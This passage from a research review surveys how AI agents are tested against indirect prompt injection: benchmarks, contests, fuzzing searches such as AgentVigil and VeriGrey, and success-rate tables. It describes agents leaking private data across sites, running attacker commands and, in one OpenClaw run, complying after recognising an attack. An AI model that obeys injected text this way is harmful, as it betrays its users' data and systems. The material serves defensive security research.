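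Outsiders could check little of this. Google doesn't report the number of runs, the success rate before or after the repairs, or what the variations were. Someone who repeated an original attack and saw it fail wouldn't know which defence had stopped it. A confirmation request would be visible, but it leaves the decision to the user, and Google doesn't say how often users approve. The researchers couldn't tell which defences their original attacks had faced, either. In June 2025, months after those attacks, Google described several layers of defence for Gemini, and the researchers could say only that these had been either ineffective or not yet in use at the time of the study.

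The paper estimates that the risk could fall to between "very low" and "medium" with a set of defences that the researchers propose, such as keeping the context of each part of the assistant separate. They reached this estimate by scoring the six factors again and report no new attacks on the repaired product, so it does not show how well Google's own repairs work.

### Private data carried between websites

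In June 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced SOPBench, a larger test of agents that browse the web. It is named after the same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule that stops a script on one website from reading the data that another website shows the user. An agent can get around this rule without exploiting a software flaw, because it reads a page on one site, keeps the contents in its history and can later type them into a page on another.

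In each run, the user asks the agent to do something on a site with private data, such as a bank or a pharmacy. The user then goes to a second site and asks for an ordinary task there, such as replying to a post. The second page contains injected text intended to make the agent write the private data into that page. SOPBench has ten kinds of private site and five kinds of destination, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, for 50 combinations.

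The researchers tested three open-source agents by script, each with three underlying models. They ran every combination 100 times, which came to 45,000 runs for the simpler of their two kinds of attack. They had to operate two commercial products, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, by hand, and managed 3 runs per combination. With three models on Comet and one on Atlas, that still came to 600 runs, each with two tasks.

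Atlas leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs, or 66%. Comet's rate was between 61% and 67% with each of its three models. Rates differed more between destinations than between products or models, as the figures for Atlas and two of the Comet models show.

| Destination page | Atlas, GPT-5.5 | Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
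| Discord | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| GitHub | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reddit | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Google Forms | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All | 99 of 150 | 92 of 150 | 100 of 150 |

Results were worst for forms in every column, probably because forms are meant to collect data and filling one in looks like the user's task. The scripted runs support this. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data into forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private site, but into Reddit pages in only 3% to 42% of runs.

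The results for single combinations in Comet and Atlas are much weaker evidence. Atlas carried data from a document site to GitHub in 0 of 3 runs and private messages to Discord in 3 of 3, but three runs leave a very wide margin of uncertainty around each result. Each run also used a different pair of pages and different requests, so a result of 2 out of 3 may mean that the attack works some of the time on any given pair, or that it always works on two of the pairs and never on the third.

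Two choices in the design push the rates down. First, a run counted as a leak only if the text written into the page exactly matched the data that the attacker wanted. An agent that copied four of five fields, or put the data in its own words, scored as safe. Second, Comet and Atlas faced only hand-written injected text. The open-source agents also faced text that a program revised over many attempts, which generally worked better. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and Reddit pages, the range rose from 3–42% to 31–73%. Comet and Atlas weren't tested this way because each revision meant running the whole two-site task again, which was too much work by hand. Their rates of 61% to 67% therefore don't measure how often they would leak data to a more persistent attacker.

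Other choices push the rates up. The researchers matched each attack goal to the private data the user had just been handling, but a stranger posting on a forum can't know whether the next visitor has come from a bank or a pharmacy. All the pages for Comet and Atlas were also synthetic, which kept invented data off real services but may have changed how the products behaved. For example, a vendor's special rules for Reddit might not apply to a lookalike page at a different address. The researchers also tested saved copies of real pages on BrowserOS, where the rate with GPT-5.4 was between 40% and 98%, so the effect does not depend on model-generated pages. They report no such test for Comet or Atlas.

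The clean comparison is also incompletely reported. Wang and colleagues say they saw no leaks when they removed the injected text and the agent visited the two sites one after the other, but they don't give the number of clean runs or make clear whether these included Comet and Atlas. Either browser is unlikely to post bank details to Reddit unprompted in anything like 60% of runs, so the main finding stands. Still, a handful of clean runs on each product would have taken little effort compared with the 600 others.

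The researchers also built a fix for BrowserOS. It tracks which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data into a different site. The leak rate on their tests fell to zero, but they don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. The result therefore shows that the browser asked for approval, but not whether users would refuse.

### What a tester can inspect on their own machine

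An outsider can observe much more when testing coding agents. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, on a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. The attack surface was a rule file, in which developers describe a project's conventions. Many programmers download such files from strangers and add them to their own projects. The user asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and the attack goal was to make it run a particular kind of harmful command.

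The researchers took 314 goals from a public library of commands that security teams use to test their defences. They used the editor's ordinary interface, but a script rather than a person opened the editor, made the request and waited up to three minutes. The script recorded each command with its arguments and time, and saved the changed project. The researchers tested each goal on five projects with Cursor's automatic choice of model, and on one of those projects with four other combinations of editor and model, for a total of 2,826 tests. The attacks' success rate ranged from 41% to 84%.

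Records of this kind can distinguish failures that would otherwise look the same. When Copilot ran with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of tests ended with only harmless commands, such as listing files, and 12% with no commands at all. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the shares were 21% and 27%. An agent that runs no commands gives little evidence of how it would treat a harmful one, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect its working habits. Liu and colleagues could see that a command never ran, but they usually couldn't tell whether the model had rejected it or passed over that part of the file, because the editors didn't expose their internal logs.

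The results also show why testing the underlying model alone isn't enough. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's commands in 69% of tests inside Cursor and 52% inside Copilot. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran them in 74% or 77% of tests in Cursor (the paper gives both figures) and 41% in Copilot. These comparisons come from a single project, and the researchers ran each test once, but with 314 tests on each side, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The wording of the user's request mattered less. With each of five different requests, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded.

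Both editors ran with automatic approval switched on, so the success rates, including the 84%, don't apply to somebody who reads every command first. The researchers say that many developers work this way, and cite users who ask for the option, so it is still a fair configuration to test. The attacks counted as successes include some that started but did not finish. In a sample of these successes that two of the researchers checked by hand, about 90% had carried out the whole harmful action.

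Checking saved files can reveal a successful attack that a list of commands would miss. In 314 further tests, the goal was to leave the harmful commands in the project's own source code, where they would take effect whenever somebody ran the program. The researchers found them there in 277 tests. A developer who approves each command by hand could run such a program without suspecting anything, and a tester who watched only the approval requests might have recorded that the attack failed.

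### What browser traffic reveals

Website chatbots fall between hosted agents and local programs. The model runs elsewhere, but visitors can use their browser's developer tools to read the messages it exchanges with the chatbot. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) used this method to study 17 website chatbot plugins, together used by more than 10,000 sites. They installed every plugin on their own test site, filled the site with product pages and watched what the browser sent and received.

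Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the plugins could automatically copy a site's text into the chatbot's knowledge without separating the owner's text from visitors' text. A customer review could therefore carry an injection. To see whether chatbots picked up reviews in practice, the researchers randomly chose 100 working chatbots on shopping sites, all with the same popular plugin. On 36 of the sites the product pages showed customer reviews, and the researchers asked those chatbots about customers' complaints. In 13 cases the chatbot repeated details from a review.

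The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the 13% measures exposure, not successful attacks. Exposure here means that a stranger's words can reach the model, which is the first thing an attacker needs. The figure is probably an underestimate, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. This design is useful for live sites where nobody has given permission for an attack, since it needs only harmless questions and existing text.

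Besides the conversation, the same plugin's browser traffic showed which tools the chatbot called, with what arguments, and what each tool returned before the model had processed it. The page's code also listed the tools that the owner had switched on. In April 2025 the researchers found 144 chatbots with active tools, including web search, appointment booking and messages to the company's Slack channels. An ordinary visitor could therefore see much of the trace, which normally requires grey-box access. It is worth checking the browser's developer tools before concluding that a product exposes none of its trace. However, Kaya and colleagues consider the exposure a design flaw, and a vendor that agrees may fix it at any time.

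The site's owner may see less than a visitor does, because most of the plugins that copied site content didn't record in the owner's dashboard which passages they had passed to the model. An owner who noticed a strange answer would have trouble finding the review that caused it.

Each message to the model carries a label that marks it as the developer's instructions, a user's message or a tool's output, and this label determines how much authority the model should give the message. The traffic didn't show the labels for most of the plugins that connect through their own company's servers, so the researchers set the chatbot to a debugging mode on their test site and asked it which label a passage had carried. They asked about five products and took the majority answer. In their checks, this gave the right label whenever the model complied with the request, but the method relies on a model's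 account of its own input. From these answers and the logs available for the other plugins, they concluded that seven plugins gave copied web text the label meant for the developer's instructions.

To find out how much the label matters, Kaya and colleagues built and attacked a local simulation of a shop's chatbot. With five OpenAI models and a loosely written system prompt, injections in the retrieved pages succeeded in 19 of 50 runs when they carried the developer's label and in 4 of 50 when they carried the tool label. In the simulation, the researchers could change one setting at a time, which they couldn't do on somebody else's website. But these rates may not apply to a live chatbot with the same plugin, which may have a different model, a stricter prompt or no reviews on its pages.

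## Automated search and public contests when only the outcome is visible

Most of the manual tests described so far used a few injected texts that the researchers had written in advance. If such a test gives a low success rate, the agent may be resistant or the texts may be poor. A tester can look for better texts by running a program that varies existing texts and keeps what works, or by offering the public prizes for them. Both approaches need far more attempts than one person can make through a chat window, and researchers have mostly tried them on simulated agents.

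### Why a fixed list of attacks understates risk

AgentDojo is an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack team chat. It pairs user tasks, such as summarising unread emails, with attack goals, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider, in more than 900 combinations. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's action took place.

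In early 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test how much a fixed list of attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest attack already on the list succeeded against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, and the best succeeded in 81%. They developed the new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so the higher rate doesn't come from tailoring the attacks to the tasks used for scoring. The model is long out of date, but a gap of 70 percentage points is a good reason to distrust any low rate from a public list.

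Public lists also become less useful over time, because developers can train their models on them. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research on twelve published defences. Most were originally reported to let through almost no attacks, but once attackers adapted to them, most of the twelve let through more than 90%.

An adaptive search can also miss many attacks if it keeps returning to a trick that already works. In one test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique. A thorough search would have found those attacks without the restriction. In another study they cite, a search that kept refining its successes had a slightly higher success rate than one that kept trying new ideas (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found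 only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 81. A company that wants to repair its product would learn more from the search that kept trying new ideas.

### Searching with only a yes or a no

In the supplier-list test, the outside mailbox either receives the canary or stays empty. If a program tries 100 texts and the mailbox stays empty every time, the results don't show which text came closest, so the program has no basis for choosing the next one. Fuzzers, which search for inputs that crash ordinary software, have a similar problem, but they can often record which parts of the code each input reached. Someone testing a hosted agent usually has no comparable information.

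Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, adapted fuzzing to agents in May 2025. Their program repeats a loop:

1. It starts with a collection of injection templates from earlier research and other public sources.
2. A helper language model writes variations on one of them.
3. The program plants each variation in a set of tasks, runs the agent on them and records whether each attack goal was met.
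4. It scores the variation, adds it to the collection and picks the next text to vary, favouring those with high scores but leaving some room for those it has hardly tried.

The third step gives a finer signal. Each task still gives only a yes or a no, but the share of tasks in which a text works can take many values. A text that works in 3 tasks out of 20 scores higher than one that works in 1. A text also earns a bonus for working in a task where every earlier text failed, which discourages the program from collecting easy successes. Scoring this way requires many agent runs per variation, and it helps only if some tasks are easy enough to give a few successes, because two texts that both work in 0 tasks out of 20 get the same score.

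Wang and colleagues tested the program on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a set of attacks on agents that carry out visual tasks on simulated websites.

| Test and underlying model | Hand-written attacks that came with the test | AgentVigil's starting collection | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

The paper emphasises that the final rates are nearly double those of the hand-written attacks. On AgentDojo, a better starting collection accounted for 25 of the 33 points gained, and the search itself added only 8. On VWA-adv, the search added 16. The gains carried over to AgentDojo tasks that the search had never used. Against o3-mini, at least one of the five best texts worked on 65% of these tasks, compared with 34% for the hand-written attacks.

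The attack texts found by searching against o3-mini carried over poorly to some other models. On the same new tasks, they succeeded in 19% of cases against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hand-written attacks did better against both, with 25% and 8%. So a search can find attacks that work very well against one model but rarely against another.

The paper also describes a real-world trial in which a planted customer review sent a shopping agent to web addresses chosen by the attacker. For ethical reasons, the researchers ran it on a local copy of a shop built with widely used open-source software. They give no success rate. The trial shows that the texts could work against a research agent on a realistic shop page, but it did not test a commercial agent.

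### Two automated methods compared

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) compared two established search methods in AgentDojo. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the model's weights to calculate which token changes would make the model more likely to agree to the attacker's request. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) only needs to query the agent. One language model writes candidate texts, a second scores the agent's response to each from 1 to 10, and the search continues from the highest-scoring texts.

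The researchers combined five user tasks with four attack goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments, which gave 80 pairs. They ran each search four times and tried each resulting text six times. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of trials and GCG in 24.1% when each had to find wording for many tasks at once. Tailoring the text to each pair barely changed these rates. Against GPT-5, TAP's rate fell to 4.7%, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs.

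A version of GCG that swapped tokens at random did about as well as the normal one, so the calculation from the weights contributed little in this set-up and with this computing budget. This does not show that an attacker gains nothing from having the weights, because other white-box methods have done much better. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which such attacks raised success rates above 50% against all eight agent defences it tested.

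After each attempt, TAP gave the model writing the attacks the score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls the attempt had triggered. For an agent product, this is grey-box access, although the paper calls the method black-box. AutoPI, the newer search by Damianakis and Psounis, also reads tool calls. It succeeded in more than 70% of its AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B. A tester can't infer from either result how well the method would work with an outside mailbox as the only source of information.

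The result also depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP's rate for reusable wording against Qwen3-4B dropped from 45.2% to 10.7%. Safety training also interfered with the searches. With GPT-5-mini, about 23% still ended in a refusal or an empty text after the researchers tried to reduce the problem. Some of the refusals were injections that warned the target not to trust them.

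A search that finds nothing may therefore reflect a weak attacker. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well the attack tools themselves perform. They ran four automated red-teaming services, including Promptfoo and Microsoft's PyRIT, against ten open-source agent applications on their own machines, and a separate program checked each claimed success. The services' success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%, and together they succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. Some scenarios involved messages sent straight to the agent, so these aren't rates for indirect injection alone. Still, a customer learns little about an agent from one such service's clean report unless the service has succeeded against targets with known weaknesses.

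The June comparison also tested whether GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B would work on seven other models. They succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on three larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reusable texts reached 7.7%. The researchers conclude that attacks developed on small open models don't carry over to leading ones. However, they tested transfer only with GCG, whose output is mostly strings of odd tokens fitted to one model. TAP's attacks might transfer better because they are written in ordinary prose.

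### A contest with 464 attackers

People can also search for attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The agent called tools for jobs such as shopping and healthcare in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. The published results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round.

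The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the figures are more useful for understanding contests than for choosing a product.

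Contestants had far more information than an ordinary outsider. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, knew the exact action they had to cause, including the tool call and its arguments, and saw how the agent responded to each attempt. To have the same information in the running example, the supplier would have to read the manager's earlier messages, know precisely how the agent's email function worked, and see the agent's responses. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters normally used with some of the models, so the contest tested underlying models in simulated settings and left out much of what a customer buys.

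Other rules lowered the success rates. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. A company whose records had leaked would count all of those as successful attacks. The rates also include every attempt in the denominator, although contestants could see the agent's response before requesting a verdict and requested one for only 67,634 attempts. About 13% of those succeeded.

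The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report cover only the texts that this particular crowd tried, so they aren't an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, as the researchers call them. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants hadn't run out of attacks that worked. The average also mixes beginners with experts, and the 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One determined expert could do much better than the average. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, and write that their results, obtained under generous test conditions, neither estimate the risk in real use nor limit what other attackers could achieve.

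It is harder to say how much a realistic contestant should see. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that the winner of an earlier contest, who had to attack an email assistant without reading its replies, objected that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". The objection is fair for any product with a public subscription, but an attacker's own account shows only how the agent behaves in general, not what a particular victim has been asking it.

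A contest can find attacks that no list contains. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known attacks. Automated searches can also use contest results. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade partly on techniques from its contest platform. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions. According to the report, Shade had trained against Claude models, so readers should be cautious about comparing its success rates across models.

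### What keeps these searches off hosted products

None of the searches above ran on a hosted agent product as customers buy it, partly because of the work involved. AgentVigil produced 100 variations for VWA-adv. Testing each on only ten tasks, at three minutes per run, would take 50 hours, plus the time needed to plant each text and clear the agent's memory. Similar work kept the SOPBench researchers from revising their attacks on Comet and Atlas.

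A script could do the clicking, but using one may break the product's terms. OpenAI's *Education Terms*, which matter to university testers, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses bars customers from circumventing rate limits, usage limits or "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Read literally, the last phrase would rule out even a manual injection test. OpenAI can hardly intend this, since it invites reports of injections through its Safety Bug Bounty, but that invitation doesn't clearly cover a script that sends thousands of requests. Spreading a search over several accounts to get around a usage limit would be a clearer breach. A tester who needs automation should ask for written permission that states how many runs the script will make and how fast.

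Each attempt also requires a full agent run, including all the pages and files the agent reads. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) capped each attack at 500,000 input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and ten minutes. At that cap, a search of 100 attempts could use 50 million input tokens, and some of the methods the paper compared made several hundred attempts.

Account bans harm the tester's results more than the budget. Damianakis and Psounis point out that every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If the vendor then bans the account, the search ends early. The vendor might also quietly tighten a filter. Later attempts would then face a different product from earlier ones, and a single success rate for the whole search would mean little. Companies can avoid these problems when they attack their own models. OpenAI, for example, trained its automated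 attacker in simulated agent tasks that it adapted from existing training environments (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

Outsiders have a better chance with agents they can run on their own machines. Mao and colleagues ran automated searches on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with a fresh sandbox for each attack. Only one of their test sets consisted entirely of indirect injections. In that set, the attacks they had developed succeeded in 9% to 41% of 56 new cases, with one attempt per case. However, they connected both agents to models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the rates don't apply to either product with its usual model. Testers can also record a local agent's tool calls and use them to guide the search, as VeriGrey does.

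A practical compromise for testing a hosted product is to search on a local stand-in and then try a few dozen of the resulting texts on the real product by hand. The choice of stand-in matters a great deal. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful contest attacks on other models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A text that succeeds on the product reveals a real flaw, but if all the texts fail, the stand-in may have been too easy to beat.

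## Testing with a record of the agent's tool calls

When an injected text fails on a hosted product, the outside mailbox stays empty and the tester has to guess why. A trace can usually narrow down the reason. In the supplier-list test, an empty mailbox could go with any of these records:

| What the trace contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No call to open the list | The agent never read the injected text, so the run is no evidence of resistance |
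| The list's contents without the hidden line | A filter or file converter removed the line |
| The hidden line, but no email call | The model overlooked or rejected it |
| An email call, then a refusal or error | The model complied, but a permission or approval step stopped it |
| An email call that succeeded | The email left but didn't arrive, perhaps because of a spam filter |

Where the log is taken matters because a filter may sit between the tool and the model. Some logs record what the tool returned, and others record what the model received.

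A trace can also change how to interpret a success rate. Suppose the records leak in 6 of 50 runs, and the traces show that in 20 of the others the agent never opened the list. The attack then succeeded in 12% of all runs, but in 20% of the 30 runs in which the agent read the injected text. The 12% is closer to the company's risk per request, while the 20% better describes how the product handles injected text.

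*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent about the week's meetings. When the injected text came back with the calendar, the agent's next step was to email the attacker. The researchers then moved the text to a contact lookup, which would have been the second step. The agent answered from the calendar without looking up a contact, so it never saw the text. Without the trace, a tester would have concluded that the agent had resisted the injection.

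Some traces also include the reasoning that the model writes before each call. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a planted instruction to open remote access to a machine. The model identified the injection in its reasoning and went back to writing documentation. In another run, the agent's commands echoed the injected text closely enough for a judge model to classify the run as compromised, but an automatic check found no harmful change to the files. A tester who sees only the outcome would record both runs as failed attacks, although the agent was much closer to complying in the second.

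The agent's reasoning also helps trace a harmful action back to its source. *AgentTracer* (2026), a tool that does this from an agent's logs, works less well when it has only the tool calls. In 45 test cases where injected text saved in one session took effect in a later one, it found the entry point more than 85% of the time. Tracing an injection across sessions this way requires the earlier session's log to have been kept.

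### From code branches to tool calls

A trace can also guide the search for attacks. The idea comes from grey-box fuzzing, a standard way of testing ordinary software. To test an image viewer, a fuzzer might take a valid image, change a few bytes at random and open the result to see whether the viewer crashes. A black-box fuzzer gets no other information. For a grey-box fuzzer, the tester first adds code to the viewer that records which branches (paths the program takes only under certain conditions) each file reaches. If a changed file reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, even if the viewer didn't crash. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs such fuzzers on open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

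Code branches are a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. An agent that reads a file and one that overwrites it may run much the same code, because the language model chooses between the two tools. In VeriGrey, published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced branches with sequences of tool calls. They wrapped each tool in a few lines of code that record its name and arguments and then run it as usual. The search works as follows:

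1. VeriGrey runs the agent with a set of standard injected texts and stores the resulting sequences of tool calls.
2. It picks one text and has a language model write a variation.
3. It runs the agent again, with the variation in the content that a tool returns.
4. If the run meets the attack goal, VeriGrey saves the text as a success.
5. If the run fails but produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps the text for further variation.

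VeriGrey makes more variations of a text if it led the agent to use a new tool, go from one tool to another for the first time, or make a new sequence of tool calls. In the supplier-list test, one text might make the agent search the address book for the first time without sending anything. A method that checks only the mailbox would treat this like any other failure, but VeriGrey would keep the text.

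VeriGrey also varies the texts differently from a simple fuzzer. It gives its helper model a guess at the user's request, and the model fits the injected text to that guess. This step doesn't depend on logs, but it greatly affects the results.

### How much the log signal contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. For each task, VeriGrey had up to 100 runs to meet an average of 8.7 attack goals, or about 11 runs per goal. They measured the share of goals met at least once, so a goal met in one run counted as much as a goal met in ten. The same language model ran the agent and wrote the attacks.

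| Underlying model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The 33-point gain highlighted in the paper's abstract doesn't measure the value of logs, because the baseline both lacked the log signal and varied its texts at random, without fitting them to the user's request. Zhang and colleagues wrote this baseline themselves, inspired by AgentVigil, whose code was not public. Their version kept every variation and varied each one once, whereas AgentVigil favours texts that have worked before, so it may be a weaker baseline than AgentVigil itself.

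A better estimate comes from a further test with GPT-4.1, in which the researchers switched off one feature at a time. Together with the baseline, this gives all four combinations:

| How the search varied texts | Without the log signal | With the log signal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.7% (baseline) | 44.0% |
| Fitted to the user's request | 59.6% | 70.7% |

The full tool lost 11.1 points without the log signal and more than twice that without the fitted variations. (The paper gives the second loss as 25.8 points, although its own rates imply 26.7.) With random variations, the log signal added only 6.3 points, and part of that may come from other differences between the baseline and VeriGrey. So for GPT-4.1, the log signal added roughly 6 to 11 points. Its contribution on the other two models is unknown because the researchers didn't repeat the test on them.

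Logs helped most with the hardest goals, which take many steps or involve sensitive actions. Without them, VeriGrey's rate on those goals fell 21.7 points, from 43.3% to 21.6%, compared with 9.0 points on easy goals. This is probably because a search based only on the final outcome can't distinguish a run that completed five of six steps from one that never started. Logs are likely to help less with a goal that takes a single call, such as sending one email.

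How effective a defence appears can also depend on the search used to test it. On 31 of the user tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the model after every tool call. It cut the baseline's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A different defence, which restricts the agent in advance to the tools that the task seems to need, cut VeriGrey's rate to 17.4% and hardly affected ordinary work. An injection detector stopped almost as many attacks, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 85.0% to 50.4%.

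### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

AgentDojo is a simulation, so Zhang and colleagues also tried VeriGrey on two agents that people use. Both are open source and run on the tester's own machine, so testers can add recording code.

In the test of Gemini CLI, the user asked for a bug fix and then a security scan. The scan came from an outside tool that the attacker controlled. The agent ran in a disposable container, with every action approved automatically. VeriGrey achieved 9 of 10 attack goals and the black-box baseline achieved 6. This is weak evidence for the value of logs, because the test covered only one user task and ten goals, and the two search methods again differed in more than their use of logs.

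The traces from this test are more informative than the totals. VeriGrey failed at only one goal, which required the agent to schedule a program from the internet to run repeatedly. The agent never scheduled the program, but in one run it downloaded it and ran it once. The totals count this goal as a failed attack, but a company would treat that run as a serious incident. The baseline's texts also failed at this goal, but the agent recognised the attack every time, which is a much better outcome for the company.

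These records also help testers find why an attack worked. Gemini CLI restricts many of its tools to the project's folder but does not restrict its command line, and VeriGrey exploited that gap to meet the three goals that no other method met. Google could close the gap without retraining the model. But the records cover only the program on the user's machine. Google runs the models on its own servers, so the records would not show a filter there.

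OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills", each a script with written instructions. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills that security scanners had flagged as malicious. In their original form, only one made OpenClaw misbehave, whichever of three models OpenClaw ran on. VeriGrey then altered the skills, using up to 20 runs per skill. The altered versions made OpenClaw misbehave in all ten cases with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

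Those results show that skills which fail as written can become dangerous after revision. The researchers ran no black-box search for comparison, so the logs' contribution is unknown. They also chose skills whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the trace, so these ten may not represent malicious skills in general.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead testers about whether an attack succeeded. In one OpenClaw run, the agent noted that the skill's instructions were probably an attack, but it carried on and eventually ran the attacker's command. A tester who searched the traces for signs of suspicion and counted those runs as safe would have misclassified this one.

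### Flaws that need several tools

VeriGrey can only find sequences of calls that the agent happens to make. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) instead read the source code of an agent's tools to find dangerous ones, which could run commands, query databases or fetch arbitrary web addresses. They then worked backwards to the tools that could feed content into them. For example, an agent might search the web, download a file, save it and run it, with each step looking reasonable by itself.

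Next, a language model wrote a user request meant to make the agent follow the chain, and revised it if the trace showed the agent doing something else. In a sample of 200 chains, this raised the share of runs that completed the intended chain from 27% to 95%. The researchers confirmed 365 flaws across 20 open-source agents with 998 tools, but would have confirmed only 96 without using traces this way. Of the 365 flaws, 302 required more than one tool.

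Only 140 of these flaws involved outside content, as in indirect prompt injection, while the other 225 required a malicious user. The results are also hard to use for estimating risk, because the researchers designed the requests to force the agent down a particular route. A confirmed flaw shows that the route exists, but an ordinary user's requests might never lead the agent there. ChainFuzzer's results are therefore most useful to developers deciding which connections between tools to restrict.

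Wu and colleagues call their method grey-box, but it needs more access than VeriGrey does. A customer who has only an exported log of tool calls couldn't use their method, because it requires the tools' source code.

### Seven surfaces on a live machine

Full traces are also useful without automated search. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) tested OpenClaw on a rented server with working test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The researchers planted a fixed set of injected texts and harmful code on seven surfaces, making 169 cases, and ran every case with five underlying models. The attack goals included switching off the firewall and sending money.

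For each case, the researchers recorded the tool calls the agent proposed, the calls it made and the results. A judge model read the trace, and the researchers also checked for real effects, such as sent emails, transactions and changed firewall settings. They counted an attack only if the injected text had influenced the agent and the attack had achieved its goal, which excluded the agent's ordinary mistakes.

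| Surface (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats, three services (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorials (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
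| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

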